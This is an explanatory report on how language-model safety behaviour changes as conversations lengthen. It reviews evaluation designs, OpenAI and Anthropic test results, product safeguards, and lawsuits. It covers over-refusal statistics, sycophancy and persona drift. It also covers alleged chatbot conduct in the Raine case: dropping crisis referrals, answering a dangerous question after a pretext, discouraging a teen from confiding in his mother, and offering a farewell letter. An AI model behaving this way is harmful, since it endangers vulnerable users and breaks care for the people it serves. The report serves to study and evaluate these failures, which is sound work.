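# How language model safety behavior changes as conversations get longer

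## What safety behavior and conversation length mean

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers train these models further to decline dangerous requests, direct people at risk toward help and follow certain rules. These safety behaviors can change during a conversation. A chatbot may give a crisis hotline number when a user first mentions suicide, but leave it out hundreds of messages later when the same user writes something just as alarming. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave nearly this example in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). In some experiments, though, models became more protective as the conversation grew.

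This report covers users who are not trying to defeat a model's safeguards, and treats deliberate attacks spread over many turns as a separate matter. However, *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a long conversation may weaken trained safeguards whatever the user intends.

### Refusals, crisis referrals and rules

A refusal is a reply that declines all or part of a request on safety grounds. Researchers usually report a refusal rate, the share of test requests that the model declined, and they mostly use software to classify the replies. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, had a second language model (an LLM judge) label each reply. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used a classifier built for the task to label chatbot replies to the messages of people who had experienced delusions. It labeled 5.4%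 of the replies as refusals and another 6.5% as disclaimers.

A model's refusal rate can rise because the model has become more cautious or because it can no longer handle a very long input. Hadeliya and colleagues suspected that something other than safety training had caused some of the refusals they counted. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) provides similar evidence. It put questions based on a false premise into increasingly long inputs, and Claude Haiku went from answering all of them at 2,000 tokens to declining 89.6% at its ceiling of 128,000. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it protects nobody. A model that uses software tools may also refuse a task only after starting it, so Hadeliya and colleagues looked for delayed refusals and reported how much of each harmful task the model completed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

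A crisis referral directs a person at risk to a hotline, emergency service, clinician or trusted person. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to name the 988 line in the United States and Samaritans in the United Kingdom. Whether a reply contains a telephone number is simple to check, but it says little about whether the reply was adequate, so careful studies break the judgment into parts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, had two trained raters score every reply on four scales:

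- recognition of the risk (0 to 2)
- a direct question about suicidal thoughts or immediate safety (0 to 2)
- urgency of the action recommended (0 to 4)
- appropriateness of the real-world help offered (0 to 2)

Recognition and referral are worth scoring separately. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to point users to resources. Nicholls and colleagues also used human coders, who rated referral from 0 (absent) to 3 (strongly present). LLM judges cost less than human coders but are less reliable. The judge in *DelusionEval*, which scored among other things whether a reply discouraged self-harm, matched human labels 77.9% of the time.

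The developer trains some rules into the model. The operator, a business that offers a product based on the model, writes others into a system prompt, instructions that come before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. To score adherence, researchers check replies against the rules and often record when the first breach occurs. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), a study of simulated mental-health dialogues, sorted breaches by type. In about half, the model reassured the user with certainty; in others, it slipped into the role of a professional or encouraged the user to depend on it. The study also measured the time to the first breach, which can be used to calculate a per-turn failure rate, the chance that a model fails at a given turn if it has not failed before.

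Each of these scores applies to a single reply. To show a change, a study has to apply them at several points in the same conversation, and many do not. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) criticizes mental-health benchmarks for evaluating only the last message, which hides when a problem first appeared and how it grew. One remedy, from Liu and colleagues, is to count "urgency reversals", in which a model's advice becomes less urgent from one turn to the next although the risk has risen.

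### Turns, tokens and time

Conversation length can be measured in turns or tokens. A turn is one message by the user or the model, although some studies count a message and its reply together as one turn, so "ten turns" can mean ten messages or twenty. A token is the unit of text a model reads, on average a little shorter than an English word. The context window is the text a model can take into account when it writes its next reply. According to Nicholls and colleagues, the original ChatGPT had a window of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, and could no longer use earlier material after a handful of exchanges. Some current models accept more than a million tokens. The accumulated context is everything said earlier that is still in the window. Through in-context learning, a model adapts its output to patterns in this text, including the user's tone and assumptions. Some products also carry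 details from one conversation to the next.

Elapsed time is different from the amount of text in a conversation. A model computes its reply from the text in its context window, so whether that text built up over an afternoon or several months makes little direct difference. But the person changes over time and may be sleeping less or seeing fewer people, and the developer may replace the model.

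In real use, all of these increase together. In the Raine case, in which a sixteen-year-old in California died by suicide, Morrin and colleagues count months of conversation and more than 3,000 messages about his mental health. A conversation that long contains more text and more of the model's own replies, its latest messages are further from the system prompt, and it has usually moved to more serious subjects. The people who write that much are also not a random sample of users. If a chatbot does worse in long conversations, any of these could be the reason, and a correlation between length and failure does not show which.

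The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how misleading turn number can be. They wrote eight five-message sequences in which a fictional user moved from general distress to acute suicide risk. In one condition, they sent each message in a fresh conversation, so the model had no history. Each step up in risk still nearly quadrupled the odds of a more urgent reply (odds ratio 3.94). Plotting these replies by message position would show a steep trend that conversation length could not have caused. Because risk and turn number rose together in all eight sequences, Liu and colleagues did not treat them as separate effects.

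The same content can also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found that when a simulated user expressed delusional beliefs, models were more likely to intervene at mild distress (an odds ratio of 1.62) but less likely to do so in the phase of critical harm. The number of turns can matter even when the content stays the same, at least for competence at ordinary tasks. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes work in which Philippe Laban and his team gave models the same information either in one prompt or split over several messages, in tasks such as coding and mathematics. Recent models did 33% worse with the split version, and older ones had done 39% worse.

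Statistical adjustment can separate some of these factors. Moore and colleagues fitted a model with two predictors, the number of earlier messages and how often earlier replies showed the behavior being measured. When the second was held constant, 100 more messages still lowered the rate at which chatbots discouraged harm by about 4 percentage points, but the effect on sycophancy (flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy) was indistinguishable from zero.

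### Candidate causes

The simplest possible explanation is the amount of text. A model uses a process called attention to weigh the relevance of everything in its window as it produces each token. Hadeliya and colleagues think training may concentrate on short sequences, which would make a very long input unlike most of the training data. If the amount of text is responsible, then putting 50,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated prose before a request should change the reply about as much as 50,000 tokens of real conversation would.

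Distance from instructions is a narrower idea. The system prompt comes at the start of a conversation, so each message puts more text between it and the model's next response. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) reports that LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from Meta, drifted significantly from its instructions during a dialogue. It also reports that the model's attention to the system prompt decayed, and proposes that this caused the drift. If so, repeating the rules late in a conversation should restore compliance, even though this makes the conversation longer. Distance explains less about behavior that the developer trained into the model, because that behavior has no position in the text.

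A third possibility is that the model imitates its own earlier replies. If it has gone along with a user's claims for fifty replies, its context window contains fifty examples of going along, and in-context learning makes a fifty-first more likely. If this is right, replacing the earlier replies with more cautious ones, while leaving the user's messages unchanged, should make the next reply more cautious. Liu and colleagues came close to testing this when they presented all of a user's messages in one prompt with no replies between them. But that prompt also included an instruction to consider all the information provided, so the better results can't be attributed to the missing replies.

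Rapport is the familiarity, warmth and trust that build up during a conversation. If rapport matters, a model should reply differently to the same request after a warm conversation than after a businesslike one of equal length on the same subject. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a model's internal state to measure how close it is to its trained assistant character. Models moved away from that character, a shift known as persona drift, when users disclosed emotional vulnerability. But a model's position depended most strongly on the latest user message and less on its previous position. Rapport might therefore act mainly through the latest message, although the earlier conversation shapes that message too.

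Topic drift is a gradual, unplanned change of subject from ordinary to sensitive matters. If it weakens safeguards, a model should refuse a sensitive request less often when the conversation has approached it gradually than when it comes up abruptly. The closest evidence suggests the opposite. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), an analysis of 36,951 turns from nine models, found that abrupt shifts between prompts sharply raised the risk of failure and that cumulative drift lowered it. However, the failures it measured were inconsistent answers under adversarial questioning rather than missed refusals, and conversations that last through several shifts are a selected group that may have been less prone to failure from the start.

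### Three test designs

Filler context is harmless, unrelated text that experimenters add only to make the input longer. Hadeliya and colleagues took AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for models that use software tools, and inserted up to 200,000 tokens before or after the task description. They used random tokens and fiction, and also tried Wikipedia articles on the subject of the task and descriptions of other tasks. Because experimenters choose how much text to add and where to put it, they can test bulk and distance separately. They can't test the other three causes this way, because filler contains no earlier replies by the model, no relationship and no gradual approach to the request, so a model that behaves safely with filler may still fail in a real conversation of the same length.

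In a replayed-history test, researchers place a fixed earlier conversation before the test message, so every model gets the same history. For the study by Nicholls and colleagues, a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a simulation, in a conversation of 116 turns (about 30,000 tokens) with GPT-5 Instant. The team then put none of it, the first 50 turns or all of it before the same test messages and sent them to five models. With more history, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro gave riskier replies, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly. Because the history was identical, the difference must come from the models. The design doesn't show whether the length or the content of the conversation caused these changes, because by turn 116 Lee was far more deluded than at turn 50, and the chatbot in the transcript had taken a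 name and claimed to be conscious.

Replay has another weakness, which Moore and colleagues acknowledge. They replayed real chat logs from 18 people and scored each new reply without adding it to the conversation, so the person in the log never reacts to the tested model. Another model wrote the earlier replies, which may put the tested model in a position it would never have reached by itself.

In a live conversation with a simulated user, a language model or a researcher plays the user and responds to what the chatbot writes. Replies accumulate as they do in real conversations, so this design can catch a feedback loop between the two sides, as well as a recovery. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) combined five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six user intents in conversations of at most ten turns. Concerning behavior increased as the conversations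 progressed, and did so earlier and more sharply when the simulated user sought dependence on the chatbot or glorification of their experiences. In one cluster of conversations, the risk rose and then declined. The design gives researchers less control because each conversation takes its own course. Two models being compared no longer respond to the same conversation history, and if the simulated user presses harder at every turn, length is again confounded with content. Nicholls and colleagues also doubt that a language model can reproduce a person in crisis, and they note that most such dialogues last between 8 and 20 turns, while documented cases run to hundreds or thousands of exchanges.

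Most of these tests reach the model through an API, the programming interface that software developers use, rather than the app that ordinary users see. The model may behave differently in the two, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared them directly in 20-turn conversations. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o was sycophantic in 35.5% of replies when Moore and colleagues ran it through the API, compared with 62.2% in the original transcripts, most of which came from the same model. Part of the gap arose because they deliberately chose harmful passages. Part may come from features of the app that the replay left out, such as its system prompt and its memory of other conversations. If so, tests through the API understate what some users experience.

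## What AI developers have said and measured

OpenAI published the post with the hotline example on 26 August 2025, as cases of people who had used ChatGPT during acute crises were reaching the courts. The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It gave no data for this and did not say how many messages make a conversation long, how often the safeguards had failed, which models it meant, or whether refusals and crisis referrals weakened equally.

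OpenAI also did not say what about a longer conversation makes safety training "degrade." The training can't literally wear off, because a chat doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. A longer input can only make the trained behavior less likely to appear in the next reply. The post's one figure on crises was that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies than its predecessor GPT-4o, but OpenAI did not break this down by conversation length. It also acknowledged that the classifiers it uses to block harmful output sometimes underestimate how severe the content is. When a dangerous reply gets through late in a conversation, both the model and the classifier have failed, but OpenAI has not reported whether the classifiers also do worse in long conversations.

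### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in a new set of difficult long conversations. These were based on real scenarios and chosen because models were likely to fail on them. A chart compares the August version of GPT-5 with an update of 3 October, and according to the caption, the October version is safer and holds up better as conversations grow. The user in this test asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide, so the test measures refusals. It doesn't show whether the model kept offering a hotline, which was the behavior in OpenAI's August example.

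OpenAI did not define "reliability", and the text of the post does not give the length of the conversations or a score for the August version. Eseandre Mordi described the chart in a short news item that relied on another outlet. According to Mordi, it showed that the August version's share of safe replies fell as chats got longer, while the October version's stayed near 100%. If this second-hand description is right, OpenAI measured a decline with length, and a model update largely removed it for this kind of request.

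The 95% score for long conversations is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's other scores from the same day. On more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated graders found 91% of the October version's replies compliant, compared with 77% for the August version. If length weakens safeguards, the long conversations should have scored lower than 91%. Requests for self-harm instructions don't seem to be easier for the model either. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the model's original safety document, reports that the October version gave acceptable replies to 89.0% of these requests, up from 80.5%. The long conversations probably differed in some other way, or OpenAI scored them differently, so the gap between 91% and 95% can't be used to measure the effect of length.

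OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published the month after the October addendum, describes the company's offline evaluations, the tests it runs before release, as "typically very long conversations seeded with undesired behavior from past models". These are replayed-history tests. The description appears to cover the benchmark in the October addendum too, which suggests that most of its tests were long. On that benchmark, acceptable replies rose from 27.3% to 92.6% for mental health and from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI had updated the model after only seven weeks, so behavior in long conversations can evidently change quickly with more training.

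There are two reasons to discount the size of these gains. OpenAI built the benchmark around cases its existing models handled badly, so it understates how well those models normally do and makes any later model look better by comparison. The seeding also combines two of the candidate causes, since the tested model faces both a lot of text and a run of bad earlier replies. OpenAI published no scores for the same requests in short conversations or in long ones with good earlier replies, either of which would have helped separate the effects of length and bad replies.

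OpenAI also has data from its own traffic, which outside researchers lack. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the October update and other new safeguards had cut undesired replies about self-harm and suicide by 65%. It did not break down these estimates by conversation length. heise's *ChatGPT*, a news report on the October post, noted that OpenAI's figures use different comparison models. The automated scores compare the new version with the earlier GPT-5, while clinicians compared it with GPT-4o and found 52% fewer undesired answers about self-harm and suicide. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, which could easily hide a small difference between short and long conversations.

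GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 on OpenAI's offline mental-health tests. It did slightly better in early trials with real users, although OpenAI had low statistical confidence in that result. The offline tests concentrate on near-worst cases, while most real exchanges are much shorter and easier. An average over all traffic might therefore improve while the longest conversations get worse.

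### Tests with simulated users

In the tests described so far, OpenAI fixed the dialogue in advance and scored only the last reply. By April 2026 it was also running live conversations with simulated users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), these conversations can expose problems that emerge only over long exchanges. OpenAI checks every reply and reports the share that don't violate its policies. It calls the simulated users realistic but adversarial, meaning they push the model harder than most people in distress would.

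OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports how four successive versions of the model that ChatGPT uses for quick replies performed in extended conversations. In conversations about self-harm, 84.2% of GPT-5.1 Instant's replies were free of violations. The score rose to 97.6% for GPT-5.2 Instant, then fell to 92.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 91.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI describes the last two scores as largely comparable. In conversations about mental health, which covers delusions, psychosis and mania, the last three versions all scored above 99%. Newer models therefore do not always do better in extended conversations about self-harm, even after a year in which OpenAI had made them a priority.

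An average over all replies doesn't show whether violations become more common as a conversation gets longer. If each test conversation contained ten replies from the model (OpenAI has not published the number), a violation rate of 8.7% could mean that 87% of conversations had exactly one violation, or that about 9% had a violation in every reply. It could also mean that the model never violated policy in the first five replies and did so 17.4% of the time in the last five, which would be much worse for users in long conversations. Reporting the rate by position in the conversation would show whether it rises, and OpenAI must already have the data, because it graded every reply.

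Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on the system card, also complained that OpenAI measures only whether the model violated a policy, not whether the reply helped or harmed the user. The objection matters more in a long conversation, where a reply can break no rule and still be the fortieth in a row to discuss someone's despair without suggesting that they speak to another person.

### Gains without a baseline

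OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) described risks that become clear only over a long conversation, or across several, even when each message looks harmless on its own. The company promised details and followed with *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026). OpenAI reported that "safe-response performance" in long single conversations had improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant had improved by 39% and 52% respectively. OpenAI did not publish the rates before or after these improvements, the number of test conversations or their length.

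Without a starting rate, a reader can't tell how safe the model now is. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% of replies, which leaves the model failing four tests in ten, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves it failing one in ten. The new rate can't exceed 100%, so a model that improved by 50% must have started at or below 67% (100% divided by 1.5). The table gives this upper limit on the starting rate for each result.

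| Test | Reported gain | New rate if the old one was 40% | Highest possible old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long single conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| Long single conversation, harm to others | 16% | 46% | 86% |
| Across conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 56% | 72% |
| Across conversations, harm to others | 52% | 61% | 66% |

Before the update, the model gave the intended reply in no more than two-thirds of the long suicide and self-harm tests. This limit assumes that OpenAI meant a relative increase in the share of safe replies, which is the natural reading. If it meant percentage points, the old rates would have been lower still. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so the result does not apply to ordinary use, but it shows that the problem from August 2025 remained. By then OpenAI had already reported reliability above 95% on a different set of long conversations.

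The gains also don't show how safety changes with conversation length, because OpenAI compared two versions of its system on one set of long conversations. Suppose the model replies safely in 95% of short conversations. An increase from 40% to 60% in long ones would leave a gap of 35 percentage points, while an increase from 60% to 90% would leave a gap of 5.

The May tests also measured something slightly different from the failure OpenAI described in August, in which a model responds well at first and later stops doing so. They tested whether a model could use earlier warning signs to see that a later, apparently ordinary request was dangerous. A model could improve at this without responding any more consistently to plain statements of suicidal intent. This may help explain why the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, published ten days earlier, showed no gain over GPT-5.3 Instant in the simulated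 self-harm conversations.

OpenAI claims in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the risk comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. The overview gives no rates to support this claim and doesn't compare results by conversation length. A July 2026 OpenAI post on long-running models is more about extended work sessions than conversations with people in distress.

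### Anthropic's multi-turn and replayed tests

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* in December 2025. Unlike OpenAI's May post, it gives absolute scores, reported separately for single messages, multi-turn conversations and replayed conversations. Anthropic ran all these tests without its system prompt to measure the model's own tendencies.

| Share of appropriate responses, suicide and self-harm | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
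|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Multi-turn conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversation continued midway | 36% | 73% | 91% |

All three models did well on single messages and worse in conversations. The drop cannot all be attributed to length, because the multi-turn tests are also harder to pass. In them, the model must also ask clarifying questions, offer resources without being overbearing, and avoid both refusing too much and disclosing too much. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all took the same tests. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 were 1.4 percentage points apart on single messages and 30 points apart in multi-turn conversations, so single-message tests alone would have made the older model look nearly as safe.

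For the last row, Anthropic used a technique called prefilling, in which a newer model continues an existing conversation partway through. The conversations were real ones about mental health, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through the feedback button. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies and had sometimes handled the situation badly. The newer model reads these replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change direction. Anthropic points out that this measures how well a model recovers from a bad start, not how likely it is to go wrong when it begins the conversation itself.

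Opus 4.5 scored higher on this test than on the multi-turn one, so that model was able to recover from poor earlier replies. Sonnet 4.5 scored lower and Opus 4.1 much lower. The two sets of conversations differ in more than their history, so any single gap is limited evidence of the history's effect. But scores on this test ranged from 36% to 91%, which shows that models differ widely in how well they recover from the same poor earlier replies.

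Anthropic also used prefilling to test for sycophancy, with less encouraging results. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of the conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. These rates are not directly comparable with those for self-harm, because Anthropic used a broad set of old conversations without selecting for inappropriate earlier replies, so some may have had little to correct. Anthropic still saw significant room for improvement, and attributed the differences between the models to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5.

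In a separate test, one Claude model acted out a concerning scenario with the tested model over dozens of exchanges, and another Claude model graded the transcript. All three newer models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. Opus 4.5 thus did very well in conversations it had conducted from the start, but badly when it took over one it hadn't started. Anthropic published only relative scores for the simulated conversations, so these results lack a baseline, as OpenAI's figures do.

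Later results from Anthropic don't follow a steady trend. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model responded appropriately in 94% of multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5, an earlier model, had scored 86% in December. The summary attributes the jump to 94% to updated graders that check for crisis referral, so a change in scoring may account for much of the difference, and comparing percentages from different cards is risky.

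In June 2026 Anthropic reported some regressions in how Mythos 5 responded to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. In July it described Claude Opus 5's multi-turn behavior as similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, though Opus 5's replies tended to be longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts. In its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported the reverse of the usual pattern. The model did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent models.

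These Anthropic results separate single messages from conversations, which most of OpenAI's figures do not. But the "multi-turn" category covers any number of messages above one, so the results don't show how a model's score changes from, say, the fifth message to the fiftieth. Of the two companies' results discussed above, only OpenAI's October chart plots safety against length.

### Changes to the products

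Developers have also added safeguards outside the model. Some address the user, some change which model replies, and some change what the model knows.

ChatGPT has shown break reminders since 4 August 2025, three weeks before OpenAI's statement about long conversations. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows an example, a pop-up with a message that the user has been chatting for a while and a question about whether this is a good time for a break. One of its two buttons lets the user continue. OpenAI has not said how long a session must last before the reminder appears, or whether people stop when they see it. A break may help a tired or agitated person, but the accumulated context is still there when they return to the chat. The technology newsletter Platformer observed that users can easily ignore both such messages and hotline referrals.

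Rerouting replaces the model partway through a conversation. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a router that monitors conversations as they happen and sends the sensitive parts, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. In October 2025 OpenAI began sending these parts to GPT-5 Instant, which replies faster, for users who had selected the automatic setting or a non-reasoning model. The new model presumably receives the conversation so far, including the previous model's replies. That would put it in much the same position as a model in a prefilling test, and the wide range of Anthropic's scores suggests that the benefit depends heavily on which model takes over. OpenAI has published no figures on how often the router misses a conversation that should be rerouted, or on whether it does worse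 as conversations grow.

Claude.ai uses a classifier that scans active conversations and displays a banner with crisis resources when it detects possible suicidal thoughts, or fiction that centers on suicide or self-harm. ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines, supplies the contacts for more than 170 countries. Because the banner comes from separate software, it can appear even when Claude's reply leaves out a referral. Anthropic gives no detection rate for the classifier.

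Anthropic also reported that updates to the claude.ai system prompt largely dealt with the June regressions, and that safety instructions in the prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harm. Businesses that build their own products on Claude don't automatically get these instructions. If models attend less to a system prompt as a dialogue grows, as the experiments with LLaMA2-chat suggested, such instructions would also have the least effect in the longest conversations. Anthropic could check this by running its multi-turn tests with the system prompt at several conversation lengths.

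In May 2026, OpenAI announced safety summaries, which carry information from one conversation to the next. When a conversation contains signs of serious risk, a model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about them. If the note is relevant to a later request from the same user, ChatGPT can take it into account, for example by refusing to give details it would otherwise have provided. OpenAI says that it uses the notes only for serious safety concerns and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's general memory. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should consider it. OpenAI says only that it keeps the notes for "a limited time".

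In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. OpenAI did not say who or what did the scoring. The lower factuality score matters because a mistaken summary could make ChatGPT treat a harmless request as a warning sign days later, and the user might have no idea why. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference among users for replies with or without the summaries. That is some reassurance about ordinary use, but OpenAI has not published how often a summary leads ChatGPT to refuse something it should have answered.

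## What lawsuits and chat logs show

The developers' tests used conversations designed or chosen to be difficult. Lawsuits and donated chat logs record what happened to real users over weeks or months, but much of what the public knows about them comes from one side's lawyers. A complaint contains allegations that the plaintiff still has to prove. A company's admissions carry more weight, as do findings by researchers who have read the whole transcript.

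### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide that April at age 16. Their lawyers at Edelson PC describe his conversations at length in the *First Amended Complaint*. In a *News Alert* (2025) that October, they wrote that the amendment changed the legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

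Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork, and continued until the day he died, about seven months later. He started to write about his feelings in late fall and first mentioned suicide in December. The lawyers allege that by March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. They give the following counts and attribute most of them to OpenAI's own monitoring systems.

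| Count alleged by the Raines' lawyers | Figure |
|---|---|
| Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 |
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged with over 50% confidence | 181 |
| Flagged with over 90% confidence | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week | 2 to 3 in December 2024, over 20 by April 2025 |
| Chats per day | a few dozen in January 2025, over 300 by April 2025 |

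The lawyers stress that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did, but the count does not separate harmful replies from helpful ones. Every reply that gave the full name of the American hotline, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, would add to the total. A chatbot that answered each of Adam's messages carefully and at length could also have mentioned suicide far more often than he did.

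The rise in flagged messages isn't clear evidence of weakening safeguards either, because flagged content seems to have grown about as fast as Adam's overall use. At 36 chats a day, two or three flags a week is about 1% of roughly 250 chats. At 300 chats a day, 20 flags a week is also about 1% of 2,100 chats. This comparison is rough, because the lawyers don't define a chat and their first figures come from different months. A flag also doesn't show how ChatGPT replied. A more useful figure would be the share of Adam's suicidal messages that received a crisis referral each month, which neither side has published.

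The lawyers' excerpts only partly match OpenAI's August 2025 example, in which ChatGPT correctly points to a hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that goes against its safeguards. The December reply the lawyers quote was sympathetic but contained no referral. In March, when Adam said he intended to act, ChatGPT answered with what the lawyers call "gentle suggestions to reach out for help, followed by continued engagement". The March messages were much more urgent, so the referrals may reflect the higher risk, but ChatGPT was still making them after six months. Fortune (2025) reported that it sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

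Refusals seem to have been less durable. In one exchange that the lawyers quote from March, ChatGPT resisted a dangerous question and offered crisis resources, then answered as soon as Adam gave a harmless reason for asking. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT had suggested this reason. The refusal lasted one message, and the same thing could have happened in a new conversation. The lawyers make worse allegations about the last weeks, including that ChatGPT advised Adam in late March not to confide in his mother and offered in April to help him write a farewell letter. Nothing they quote from the fall is comparable, but he hadn't yet raised such subjects then.

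According to the lawyers, the moderation system rated the last image Adam uploaded, hours before his death, at 0% for self-harm risk, although months of conversation made the image's meaning plain. If so, the system did not take the conversation into account, and a longer history could not have made its score more accurate.

One of the two explanations the Raines' lawyers offer for what went wrong is that safeguards weaken in long conversations. They cite OpenAI's August statement, which admits this about the product in general but not about Adam's chats. They also cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which reports that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in OpenAI's single-prompt tests and 73.5% in its multi-turn dialogues. However, the dialogues may have been harder in ways other than length.

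The other explanation is that OpenAI changed its rules. The lawyers allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced outright refusals with an instruction to stay in the conversation, and that in February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. The first change came before Adam was a regular user, so it can't explain a decline during those seven months. The second change came partway through and could explain one, but according to the same complaint, ChatGPT first discussed suicide methods with him in January, before that change.

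OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused his death. It also said that Adam had told the chatbot he had risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it.

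Both accounts of the referrals could be true. The family's lawyers concede that ChatGPT sometimes gave crisis resources, and their main complaint is that it then kept talking. One hundred referrals would be roughly one for every four flagged messages, although nobody has shown that the referrals were responses to those messages. The referrals would support the idea of a decline if most came in December and January, but would count against it if most came in March and April.

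OpenAI has denied liability, attributing the harm to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, among other things. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, a 2026 overview of litigation against the company, includes the case. The Raines have asked for a jury trial, where the full chat history could become evidence. So far the public has mostly seen excerpts that their lawyers chose.

### Other lawsuits

In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits against OpenAI, four of them over deaths. According to Hindustan Times, the groups said the plaintiffs had first used ChatGPT for "general help with schoolwork, research, writing, recipes, work, or spiritual guidance". The change this describes is mainly in what people used the chatbot for, and a model has no reason to refer someone to a hotline when they ask for recipes. To show that safeguards had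 weakened, the plaintiffs would need to show that ChatGPT replied differently to similar disclosures of distress early and late in the same person's use.

Earlier, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025) describes his death as following an emotional attachment to a chatbot. An attachment can deepen without any change in the chatbot's replies, so this account shows a bad outcome but not whether the chatbot's behavior changed. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Judges generally take the plaintiff's allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling did not establish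 what the chatbot had done. The parties settled in January 2026, before a trial. Google also faces a suit over its chatbot, Gemini.

Some plaintiffs allege failures that have little to do with safety behavior weakening over a long conversation. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University claims that ChatGPT "either defectively failed to connect the dots" in its conversations with the accused gunman or was never designed to recognize the threat. A model with this fault fails because it doesn't use what it has already read, not because it becomes more permissive as the conversation continues. OpenAI tested the ability to use earlier context in May 2026. In another suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her medication. As IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy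 Patient off Medication* describes the filing, the advice was already dangerous when the model wrote the plan. That suit joined a coordinated group of claims over GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew from its consumer app on 13 February 2026.

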